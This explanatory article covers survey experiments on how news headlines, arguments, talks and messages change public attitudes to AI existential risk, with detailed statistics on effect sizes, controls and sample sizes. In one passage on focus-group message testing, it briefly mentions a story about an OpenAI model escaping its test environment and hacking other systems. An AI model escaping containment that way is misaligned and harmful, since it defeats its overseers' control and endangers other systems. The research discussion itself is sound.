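# Experiments on how information and arguments change attitudes to AI risk

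## How do experiments measure a change in attitudes to AI risk?

In experiments on attitudes to AI risk, researchers show people a message about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) and measure whether their beliefs, worries, policy views or actions change. The message may be a newspaper article, a video, a politician's statement or a demonstration of an AI system. The dangers range from immediate harms, such as lost jobs, bias and misinformation, to existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Researchers can use an experiment to test whether a particular message changes what people think, whereas an opinion poll records only what they think on a given day.

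Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran a typical trial on 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group of 2,650 people read three paragraphs by a fictitious politician who warned that automation and AI would cut jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised policies to protect workers. Two other groups read an optimistic or a balanced statement, and a control group of 3,304 people read no statement. The researchers then asked everyone whether politicians should intervene on these issues. In the control group, 64% wanted intervention. The share was 6.7 percentage points higher among people who read the warning, after adjusting for age, education, country and similar characteristics.

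Researchers call the message the treatment. The treatment effect is the average outcome in the treated group minus the average outcome in the control group, here 6.7 points. Because it is an average, it can hide differences in how people responded. Some may have moved a long way, some not at all, and some in the opposite direction.

Chance is what makes the subtraction meaningful. People who choose to read warnings about AI probably differ from people who skip them, in politics, in education and in how worried they already are. When a random draw decides who reads what, the groups resemble each other on average in all these respects, including the ones nobody thought to measure. Any later difference between them comes either from the message or from the luck of the draw. (Researchers cannot assign anyone to live through a real event, such as an AI accident, and there they have to look for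 natural experiments, in which some people happened to meet the event and others did not.)

The standard error measures how far the difference found in one trial would typically fall from the true effect by chance, if the trial were rerun many times with fresh draws. For the warning about jobs, the group sizes and the 64% baseline imply a standard error of roughly 1.2 percentage points. The effect of 6.7 points is more than five times as large, so chance is not a plausible explanation for it. The optimistic statement lowered demand for intervention by 2.6 points, only about two standard errors. Battiston and colleagues report a p-value of 0.033 for that result, which means that a statement with no effect would still produce a gap at least this wide about three times in a hundred. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

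### Units

Studies express effects in three units, and a reader who mixes them up will misjudge which message worked better. The simplest unit is the percentage point. A rise from 64% to 70.7% is 6.7 percentage points, or about 10 *percent*. But percentage points can measure different things. In the trial above, they measure the change in the share of people who gave a particular answer to a yes-or-no question. When participants instead state the probability of a catastrophe, an effect of six points means that the average stated probability rose by six, perhaps because a few people moved by forty.

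Effects are measured in scale points when a question has a fixed set of ordered answers, for example from 1 ("not at all confident") to 5 ("completely confident"). A shift of 0.3 on a five-point scale is not the same as 0.3 on a seven-point or a hundred-point scale. To compare across scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. If risk estimates have a standard deviation of 30 points, an effect of 6 points is 0.2 standard deviations. By an old rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. But J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, notes that the rule came from laboratory studies of undergraduates and that critics find it unrealistic in some other settings.

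### What the comparison group reads

The meaning of an effect also depends on what the other group saw. Battiston and colleagues gave their control group nothing, so their effect includes whatever comes from simply spending a minute thinking about AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, handled this differently. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.)

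*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* randomly assigned each expert a text to read. Some read an argument that AI poses an existential risk, such as an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, while the baseline group read a magazine article about AI that avoids the subject. Because every group read something, the difference between them is closer to the effect of the argument itself than a comparison with people who read nothing would be.

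Some trials have no neutral group. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, reran a study in which some people read that genetically modified crops prevent blindness and others read that their health effects are uncertain. Support differed by 14 to 18 points on a hundred-point scale, but that gap doesn't show which text changed people's opinions. This is an example of framing, in which a writer stresses some considerations over others so that they weigh more in the reader's judgement. A source cue is information about who is speaking, as distinct from what the speaker argues. Battiston and colleagues invented their politician so that readers would not react to a real one. They also recorded each participant's prior belief, which is what the person thought about AI and jobs before the treatment.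 An opinion recorded afterwards may already be a product of the message.

### Before-and-after studies without a control group

A simpler approach is to ask the same people the same question before and after a message. This is called a pre-post design, and it often has no control group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) used it at a Harvard book talk on March 11, 2026. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was the speaker, and Kestin moderated. About 180 people attended and 89 completed both surveys. Their mean estimate of the probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of these respondents, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

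The talk may well have caused the rise, but there was no comparison audience that heard an hour-long talk on another subject, so other explanations are possible. People may answer differently the second time because they have had longer to think about an odd question. They may also give the answers they think the organisers want, which is called a demand effect. Kestin and Soares raise the possibility of social pressure and think that anonymous polling reduces it without removing it. Forty people answered only the first survey, so how their views changed is unknown. Outside news is unlikely to explain a change over a single evening, but it is a serious possibility when weeks pass between the two surveys.

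Self-selection is a separate problem. People who come to a talk with that title are not representative of the general public, and a control group from the same audience would not have fixed that.

Many studies combine before-and-after ratings with comparisons between groups. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia each read one of several stories about AI harms and rated their concern before and after. The finding that every story raised concern relies only on the change in these ratings. The finding that some stories raised concern more than others deserves more trust because it relies on a comparison between groups.

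### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 1,000 people take part in a trial. Half read an article on AI risk, half do not, and all of them then state the probability of an AI catastrophe on a scale from 0 to 100. Answers to such questions spread widely; let the standard deviation be 30 points. The standard error of the difference between the groups is then

30 × √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 1.9 points.

By J-PAL's formula, the smallest effect that such a trial can reliably detect is about 2.8 standard errors, or 5.3 points. This assumes the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detection (the trial's "power"). *Power Rules* (Rainey, 2025) uses a multiple of 2.5, which fits a looser test for movement in one direction only. For a yes-or-no question put to the same 1,000 people, the smallest detectable effect is about 9 percentage points, according to a rule of thumb on a World Bank blog.

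Now suppose that the article's true effect is 1.3 points. The required sample grows with the square of the precision, so an effect a quarter as large needs about sixteen times as many people:

2 × (2.8 × 30 / 1.3)² ≈ 8,350 people in each group.

Few studies of AI attitudes come near that size. A smaller trial will usually miss the effect, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the article does nothing. Small trials can also overstate the effect. With 500 people per group, an estimate must exceed about 3.7 points to be significant, so any significant rise will be nearly three times the true effect or more. Comparing messages takes even more people. If a researcher divides 1,000 people among five arguments and a control group, each group has about 167 people, and the trial can reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more.

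A randomised trial can get a more precise estimate from the same number of people by asking both groups the question before the treatment and again afterwards. Much of the 30-point spread is long-standing disagreement between people who always thought catastrophe unlikely and people who always feared it, and the analyst can use the first answers to remove that part. If first and second answers correlate at 0.8, the remaining spread is 30 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 18 points. The standard error falls by 40%, and detecting the 1.3-point effect now takes about 3,000 people per group. Because the control group also answers twice, any effects of repetition that the two groups share cancel out when the groups are compared, a correction the Harvard survey lacked.

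Researchers long avoided this design because they feared that people would stick to their first answer. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, tested it in six studies and found much the same effects as in the standard design. Jordan and colleagues repeated the test on 13,163 American adults in the summer of 2024, using political topics unrelated to AI. Standard errors fell by 31 to 48% in the trials that compared separate groups, but effects also shrank by about 20% on average. If the effect of the article on AI risk shrank that much, from 1.3 points to about 1.04, the number of people needed per group would rise to about 4,700, still far below 8,350.

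Jordan and colleagues also asked participants in those trials whether their view had changed since the earlier question. Of those whose answers had changed, only 39% described the change correctly, and half reported no change. Asking people whether an article changed their mind is therefore a poor substitute for asking the same question before and after they read it.

### Four outcomes

"Attitudes to AI risk" covers at least how large people think the risk is, how concerned they are, which policies they support and how they behave. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), an overview of opinion research, stresses that what people think about AI differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do.

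A risk estimate is the probability a person gives to a stated catastrophe, so the wording of the statement matters. Kestin and Soares took their question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median answer was 5%, but told their audience to assume that companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which may have pushed answers up. They also asked people to choose from seven ranges instead of giving any number they liked, so moving to the next range could mean a change of about 5 percentage points at the ends of the scale and 20 in the middle.

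Concern is a feeling, and it need not match a person's estimate of the risk. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can worry about it more than someone who puts it at 30%. Questions about priority lie somewhere between concern and policy. At Harvard, 93% agreed before the talk that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterwards. Because agreement could rise by at most 7 percentage points, even a very persuasive talk would have produced only a small measured change, which researchers call a ceiling effect.

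Support for policy depends on the policy proposed. People agree more readily that politicians should intervene than that they should adopt a particular tax or ban, and a message can raise support for intervention in general without much effect on support for specific measures. Behaviour is harder to measure than policy support, and stated intentions can overstate it. In the trial by Battiston and colleagues, nearly 43% of participants said they intended to sign a petition about AI and automation, but about 3% of the sample signed one when a link at the end of the survey took them to the petition site. The warning about jobs, which had raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points, had no significant effect on willingness to sign.

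Some researchers now record actions directly. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested conversations with a persuasive AI system about causes such as nuclear disarmament, but not AI risk. The conversations increased the signing of real petitions by 12.8 percentage points. Participants could also click a button up to 100 times to generate donations. The main outcome of *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a trial whose plan was publicly registered in August 2026, is how participants divide $100 among four organisations. Their stated policy support is a secondary outcome.

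## Do warnings of catastrophe raise concern about AI?

People who have just read that AI could cause a catastrophe tend to rate the danger somewhat higher than people who have not. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that measured this in 10,800 people. The experiments surveyed 3,000 Americans on February 1, 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on May 21, and 4,800 Americans on June 13. Each person took part only once, through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys.

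Participants in the treatment groups saw five news headlines, each with a short opening text. One group saw headlines about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate harms, and a third about its benefits. The control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in tone or political slant.

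Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. They rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" an outcome (capability), how likely the outcome was within ten years (likelihood), and how significant it would be if it happened (impact). The table gives the effects of the existential headlines.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
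|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
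| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The last column gives p-values adjusted for the number of tests, because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data. Even if no headline had any effect, three or four of the 69 tests would give p-values below 0.05 by chance.

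The existential headlines clearly raised ratings of existential risk on the five-point scale, by 0.28 and 0.25 points, or 6 to 7% of the scale's range. On the ten-point scale, the effect was only about 3% of the range, and it is no longer significant after the adjustment. All three estimates come from the capability question, which Hoes and Gilardi themselves came to doubt because people who give a higher rating may think a catastrophe is more likely, or may only think that AI could do more damage.

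### The distraction hypothesis

Hoes and Gilardi designed the experiments to test the distraction hypothesis, which holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI causes now. In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on public debate about large risks, quotes that editorial and a *Washington Post* article from a week later, in which critics accused believers in AI catastrophe of obsessing over a single danger. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, a philosophical analysis from 2026, names the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg among those who have made the distraction argument.

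The complaint that extinction warnings distract from present harms can be about individual readers, who may worry less about biased software once they start worrying about extinction. It can also be about institutions such as newspapers, funders and legislatures, which have limited space, money and time. Some critics add that these warnings suit technology companies because they draw attention to a speculative future and away from the damage the companies' products do today.

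Hoes and Gilardi tested whether individual readers who saw existential headlines would rate immediate harms lower than the control group did. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms in the table are positive. If anything, reading about extinction made people slightly more likely to think AI could cause immediate harm as well.

The exception is the May experiment, in which the existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi give this result little weight because the adjusted p-value is just above 0.05 and the June experiment did not reproduce the fall. But the adjustment guards against false positives, so it makes their main claim, that there is no such effect, easier to support. Before the adjustment, the fall in May was one of the clearest results in the table.

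The June estimate is also less precise than its sample size suggests. Its p-value implies a standard error of about 0.15 points, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of 0.2 to a rise of 0.4. Averaging the May and June estimates gives a fall of about 0.15 points, give or take 0.2. The two estimates are further apart than would usually happen by chance, and the experiments themselves differed. Half of the May participants were British, and each May participant rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate harms, while June participants rated all of them. Together, the experiments suggest that a large distraction effect is unlikely but a small one is possible.

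Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi describes this as people being "much more worried" about present risks. But none of the three questions measured worry, and participants rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally.

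Rating scales also let participants mark every danger higher, whereas a legislator with one afternoon for AI has to choose which dangers to address. A tougher test of distraction would ask people to divide a fixed sum of money or number of votes among different AI harms after reading the headlines.

### One reading and years of news

Hoes and Gilardi chose what everyone in their experiments read, so participants who read about extinction did not miss any news about bias or misinformation as a result. Newspaper readers might, because an editor who runs a story on extinction may drop one on biased hiring software. Readers could then hear less about immediate harms for months. The experiments could not detect this. To find out whether it happens, researchers would have to record what newspapers printed over a long period and survey their readers at the same time.

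Repetition is another difference. A hundred headlines over two years might have a much larger effect than five in one sitting, or readers might tire of them and stop paying attention.

The control group had also been exposed to news about AI risk before the experiments, which researchers call pretreatment. In May 2023, nine months before the first experiment, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If the 2023 warnings had already drawn people's attention away from immediate harms, they would have done so in both groups, and comparing the groups would not show the effect.

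### The Existential Risk Observatory's surveys

In December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce existential risks, ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants answered the same questions before and after reading an article or watching a video about AI and extinction. Their mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised the estimate by an average of 4.8 points more than articles did. Kestin and Soares recorded a similar overall rise of 6.4 points at their Harvard event.

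For its other measure, "Human Extinction Events", the Observatory asked people twice to rank three events that could cause human extinction in the next century. It counted a person's awareness as raised if AI appeared only on the second list or ranked higher there than on the first. By this standard, awareness rose in 40% of participants on average, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item.

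The Observatory's measure counts people who move AI up their list but ignores those who move it down. If an article had no effect, but one in ten readers moved AI up and one in ten moved it down through simple inconsistency, the measure would still show raised awareness in 10% of readers. The questions may also have prompted people to think of AI when they made the second list, because participants had to state the probability of extinction from AI before seeing the item. A control group that read about gardening might also have listed AI more often the second time. Without such a group, we can't tell how much of the 40% would have occurred without the item.

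In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory ran seven more surveys of 50 people in the United States to compare outlets and formats. It added a question about concern, rated from 0 to 10. Two of the items it tested were *Time* articles, one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and one by Otto Barten and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

| Article or video | Rise in mean extinction estimate (percentage points) | Rise in mean concern (0–10 scale) |
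|---|---|---|
| *Time* (Yudkowsky) | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNBC | 9 | 1.3 |
| CNN | 9 | 1.5 |
| *The Economist* | about 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News video | about 8 | 0.7 |
| Fox News article | about 4 | 0.9 |
| *Time* (Barten and Yampolskiy) | about 4 | 1.3 |

*The Economist* scored highest on the "Human Extinction Events" measure, at 52%, followed by CNBC, CNN and Yudkowsky's article at 48% each. The two Fox News items scored lowest, at about 30%. In a group of 50, the difference between 52% and 48% is two people.

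Even the gap between the most and least persuasive items may be mostly due to chance. With 50 people per group, each percentage has a standard error of about 7 points, so the best and worst of seven equally effective items would still differ by about 19 points on average. The actual gap was 22 points. The December 2022 results are harder to attribute to chance. The gap among ten equally effective items would typically be about 21 points, but it was 38, so some items probably worked better than others, or some groups were easier to persuade.

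Larger groups would have made the ranking more reliable. Assigning people to the items at random would also have helped, because each item had a separate survey and the groups may have differed from the start. A control group would have helped little, since answering the same question twice probably adds a similar amount to every score and doesn't change their order much. The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets have more influence, but the outlet cannot be the whole explanation, because the two articles in *Time* are at opposite ends of the table for extinction estimates.

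### Longer warnings

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* reports a trial that Johanna ran for a master's dissertation at Oxford, with questions modelled on a 2023 opinion poll. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three full articles, all of which explained how advanced AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article focused only on the dangers, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

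The frightening article raised ratings of existential risk the most and the hopeful one the least. On a scale from 1 ("extremely low") to 7 ("extremely high"), the share of people choosing 7 rose from 2% to 9%. If the four groups were equal in size, that is about 27 people instead of 6, or a difference of nearly four standard errors. The share choosing 1 fell to a third of its level in the control group. Readers found the frightening article less credible than the others, which reduced its effect. The study used only one article of each kind, so something other than tone may explain the differences. Johanna also warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Still, the comparison with the control group supports the Observatory's basic finding that an article can raise people's estimates of existential risk.

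In a newer study, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger warning. Between January and May 2026, they gave 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and major social harms, and they analysed the 97 people who passed a reading test. After reading the packet, people had a more negative view of AI's overall effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the answers are if views changed than if they did not, was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the packet changed views about humans losing control of AI.

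The packet may not have caused the fall in confidence in safety testing, because participants answered different sets of questions about testing before and after reading it. If the second set invited gloomier answers, confidence would appear to fall whatever people had read. Another 718 people in the same study read neutral texts about AI, and subtracting their change from the packet group's would have removed this problem. Hou and colleagues instead measured the packet's effect only within the group that read it, and compared the readers of neutral texts with one another to see whether describing AI in human terms matters. The result on society's overall view of AI avoids the problem because it rests on a single question.

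*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* tested four texts on only 111 AI experts, or about 28 per text. A simple comparison of groups that small can reliably detect only differences of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more, so it would miss the smaller effects that most persuasive messages have.

In a pilot study by Wilson, an advocate of public outreach on AI risk, 52% of readers said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But the study had no control group, and people are poor at reporting how much their own views have changed.

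Films and books are much longer than any of these texts, and no randomised trial appears to have tested the best-known recent ones. The Harvard survey covered a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, not the book itself. In *The AI Doc*, a documentary released in cinemas in 2026, director Daniel Roher interviews both champions and critics of AI, according to Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future*. A trial of the film would therefore test a mixture of warnings and reassurance.

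### Why a believed warning may still fall flat

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction are a poor way to mobilise the public. They say that people defensively dismiss reminders of death, that most underestimate exponential growth, and that a danger unlike anything in their own lives is hard to engage with. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans to pick the most and least compelling messages from sets of four. Messages about existential risk ranked last among six themes.

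The existential headlines and the frightening article raised ratings of existential risk, which suggests that people do not simply dismiss such warnings. But Trippenbach and colleagues are mainly concerned with whether people will act, for instance by signing a petition, and not with risk estimates. Their test also compared messages with one another, and a warning that ranks last may still raise concern when someone reads it alone.

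Some message testers now present immediate harms before warning of catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August 2026 in which conservatives and liberals reacted to messages on AI risk. It recommends a story that begins with jobs, privacy and harm to children, moves on to an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and ends with future catastrophe. The focus groups did not use random assignment, so they cannot show whether this order raises concern more than a warning of catastrophe alone.

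Headlines saying that AI could end humanity might also move opinion less in 2026 than they did in 2024, because many voters already think it could. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May 29 to June 3. Some 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

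## Which arguments and which harms move people most?

Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments read five headlines about existential risk together, so we cannot tell which reason for worry affected them. Other researchers have tested arguments and harms one at a time. Their results suggest that people respond more to the misuse of AI, and to threats to jobs and children, than to the idea of AI systems taking over. But this evidence is thin, because the main comparison of arguments was small and the main comparison of harms measured which messages people preferred, not whether their views changed.

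### Ten arguments for existential risk

Grace and Young (2024) wrote *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. They then surveyed about 570 Americans over four rounds, with 500 in the main round, to see whether the arguments they found weakest would also fail to persuade the public. AI Impacts reported the results in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*.

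Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity "substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the risk again. Ten of the texts were the arguments for existential risk, and the eleventh was a control. The survey introduced the control, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

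In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer twice. Among those who read a real argument, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Initial estimates were high, with a mean of 24% and a median of 11%.

That is weak evidence that the arguments worked. If people who changed their answer were equally likely to go up or down, a gap as wide as 20% against 15% would appear about six times in a hundred. The 1.3 points are also a before-and-after change, not a difference from the people who read about music. *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments* (McDonald and Hanmer, 2023) found in two experiments that questioning the same people before and after a message produces larger effects than comparing separate groups. McDonald and Hanmer attribute this to people having the chance to revise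 an earlier answer.

The table lists the eleven texts by how much they raised risk estimates.

| Text | What it claims | Rise in risk estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Human non-alignment | AI may give some people the power to bring about a future that most others would find catastrophic | Top group |
| Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up the development of other dangerous technologies and put them in more hands | Top group |
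| Loss of control via speed | Events will move too fast for people to make real choices | Top group |
| Second species | AI will dominate humans as humans dominate other animals | Middle group |
| Competent non-aligned agents | Highly capable AI systems will pursue goals that conflict with human welfare | Middle group |
| Loss of control via inferiority | People will hand most decisions to AI because it decides better | Middle group |
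| Powerful black boxes | Nobody understands how AI systems work inside, so powerful ones may do great unintended harm | Bottom group |
| Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify competition that leaves everyone worse off | Bottom group |
| Large impacts | AI will change society greatly, and great changes bring great risks | Bottom group |
| Music production (control) | AI may contribute substantially to making music | Bottom group (third from last) |
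| Expert opinion | Many experts give a substantial probability to extinction or disempowerment | Last |

Grace says the top three arguments are about normal human processes getting out of hand, and the middle three are about bad new agents. But only about 45 people read each text. Even if individual changes had a standard deviation of just 10 points, the best and worst of eleven equally effective texts would typically differ by about 5 points by chance. The bottom of the table is somewhat more trustworthy than the top, because Grace and Young already thought black boxes, multi-agent dynamics and large impacts were among the weakest arguments.

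### The argument from expert opinion

Expert opinion came last, even though campaigners often cite it. A commenter on the AI Impacts post suggested that participants may have lowered their estimates towards a number they had just read, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The text gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, and most participants had already given a higher number.

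If readers of the expert text started at the overall average of 24% and moved a tenth of the way towards 5%, their average would fall by 1.9 points, more than enough to cancel the typical rise of 1.3 points.

Distrust of experts could also explain the result. Readers of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* on the web forum LessWrong likewise found expert opinion the least compelling argument. One of them complained that AI experts had a terrible forecasting record and gave dates 20 years apart when the wording of a question changed slightly. But distrust would explain why estimates failed to rise better than why they fell, because someone who distrusts experts has a reason to ignore their 5% rather than move towards it. With so few readers, the argument may also have come last by chance.

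Grace and Young published their data, so other researchers could check the anchoring explanation. If it is right, people who started above 5% should have moved down after reading the expert text, and people who started below 5% should have moved up. Both shifts should be larger than the shifts among people with similar starting points who read the other texts, because people who give an extreme answer tend to give a more moderate one when asked again, whatever they read. A new trial could test the explanation more directly by telling some people that experts say 5% and others that experts say 30%. Even a clear result would not show whether people were anchoring or sensibly deferring to experts.

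### Counterarguments and answer formats

In the first round of the survey, a list of counterarguments followed each argument. Under the "second species" argument, for example, AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but do not clearly dominate them. Of the 40 people who saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their risk estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. If a rise and a fall had been equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 80 times. Grace and Young left the counterarguments out of the second and fourth rounds, and estimates rose overall in those rounds.

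The counterarguments probably caused the reversal, but Grace and Young compared different rounds and did not randomly assign who saw counterarguments. The counterarguments also came last and went unanswered, so people may have responded to the order as much as to the content. One commenter proposed adding a reply to each counterargument, which might cancel the effect or reverse it again.

Estimates also depended on how people entered them. Some typed a number, some moved a slider, and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. Before reading any argument, people who used buttons gave substantially lower estimates than the others. Young thinks the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

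People who used sliders changed their answers more often, both up and down. Grace points out that repeating an answer on a slider is hard if you don't remember the number. The 20% who moved up and the 15% who moved down therefore both include some people who changed their answers by accident rather than because they were persuaded.

Buttons distort the results differently. A person who goes from 6% to 24% presses the same button twice and seems not to have moved, while a person who goes from 4% to 6% presses a different one. To calculate averages, Grace and Young treated each range as roughly its geometric mean, the square root of the product of its limits. This is about 2% for the 1–5% range and 11% for the 5–25% range, so the move from 4% to 6% would count as a rise of 9 points, seven times the average effect of the arguments. Grace expected buttons to hide many small changes and was surprised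 that people who used them changed their answers about as often as people who typed a number.

### Jobs, children and extinction

Existential risk ranked last among the six themes tested by Trippenbach and colleagues. The others were jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health. The researchers wrote three messages on each theme and showed each of the 1,063 participants 15 sets of four messages, asking them to pick the best and worst in each set. This method, which market researchers call maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas on a rating scale they can give every message a high score.

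Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while people more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling. However, people aged 25 to 34 responded most to inequality, and messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. The paper's abstract describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds and last or second to last in most other groups.

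Three messages are too few to represent a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, scored so low that it lowered the whole theme's score. People chose the other mental health messages as most compelling about as often as least compelling. The low score for existential risk may also partly reflect the particular sentences that Trippenbach and colleagues wrote.

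The computer chose the messages in each set at random, which stopped any theme from consistently facing weaker rivals. But nobody was randomly assigned to read about a single theme, there was no control group, and the survey did not measure concern before and after. The scores therefore show which messages people preferred, not how much any message changed their views. The test also did not record whether anyone later signed a petition or contacted a representative. In separate focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

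The paper's four authors also had an interest in the result. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and Blue State, and want to mobilise the public to demand AI regulation. They recommend starting with everyday harms, hoping that the resulting laws on safety testing, audits and liability will also reduce catastrophic risks. The paper's two favoured themes, jobs and relationships, come from Seismic's June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries. The team then wrote the messages for the test it presents as validation.

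This does not make the ranking wrong. Trippenbach and colleagues take extinction seriously and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish to see such warnings fail. Their results also partly agree with the AI Impacts survey. Weapons of mass destruction beat existential risk in their study, and the argument that AI will spread dangerous technologies ranked near the top in the survey. In both cases, people may find it easier to imagine humans using AI to do harm than AI doing harm by itself.

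### Rating a message and being persuaded by it

People's preference for a message is poor evidence that it persuades them. In the AI Impacts survey, the music text was rated third most compelling but came third from last in raising risk estimates. Participants may have been convinced that AI will help to make music, but that is not a reason to fear extinction. The ratings also varied little, with all eleven texts averaging between 2 and 3 out of 5. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their risk estimate from 26% to 0%.

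Researchers who study public campaigns, especially on health, have long argued about whether such ratings are useful. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (Dillard, Weber and Vail, 2007) combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude to what it recommended. It concluded that ratings help campaigners choose messages.

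O'Keefe (2019), in *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures*, replies that this correlation compares people, whereas a campaigner needs to compare messages. Suppose trusting people rate every warning about AI highly and become more worried, while suspicious people rate every warning low and stay calm. Ratings and worry would then correlate across people, but the warning with the lower average rating could still cause more worry. O'Keefe also cites an earlier review of 151 pairs of messages, in which the higher-rated message was actually more persuasive in only 58% of pairs, not significantly better than chance.

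Differences in actual persuasiveness tend to be small as well. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) found that choosing one message design over another typically changes persuasiveness by about 0.2 standard deviations, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10. The design that works better on average may also work worse in the next campaign. To detect a difference of this size reliably, a trial would need about 390 people per message, or fewer if it also questioned them beforehand. Testing all 18 messages by Trippenbach and colleagues without questioning people beforehand would take about 7,000 people, plus a control group.

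### Messages about biased AI

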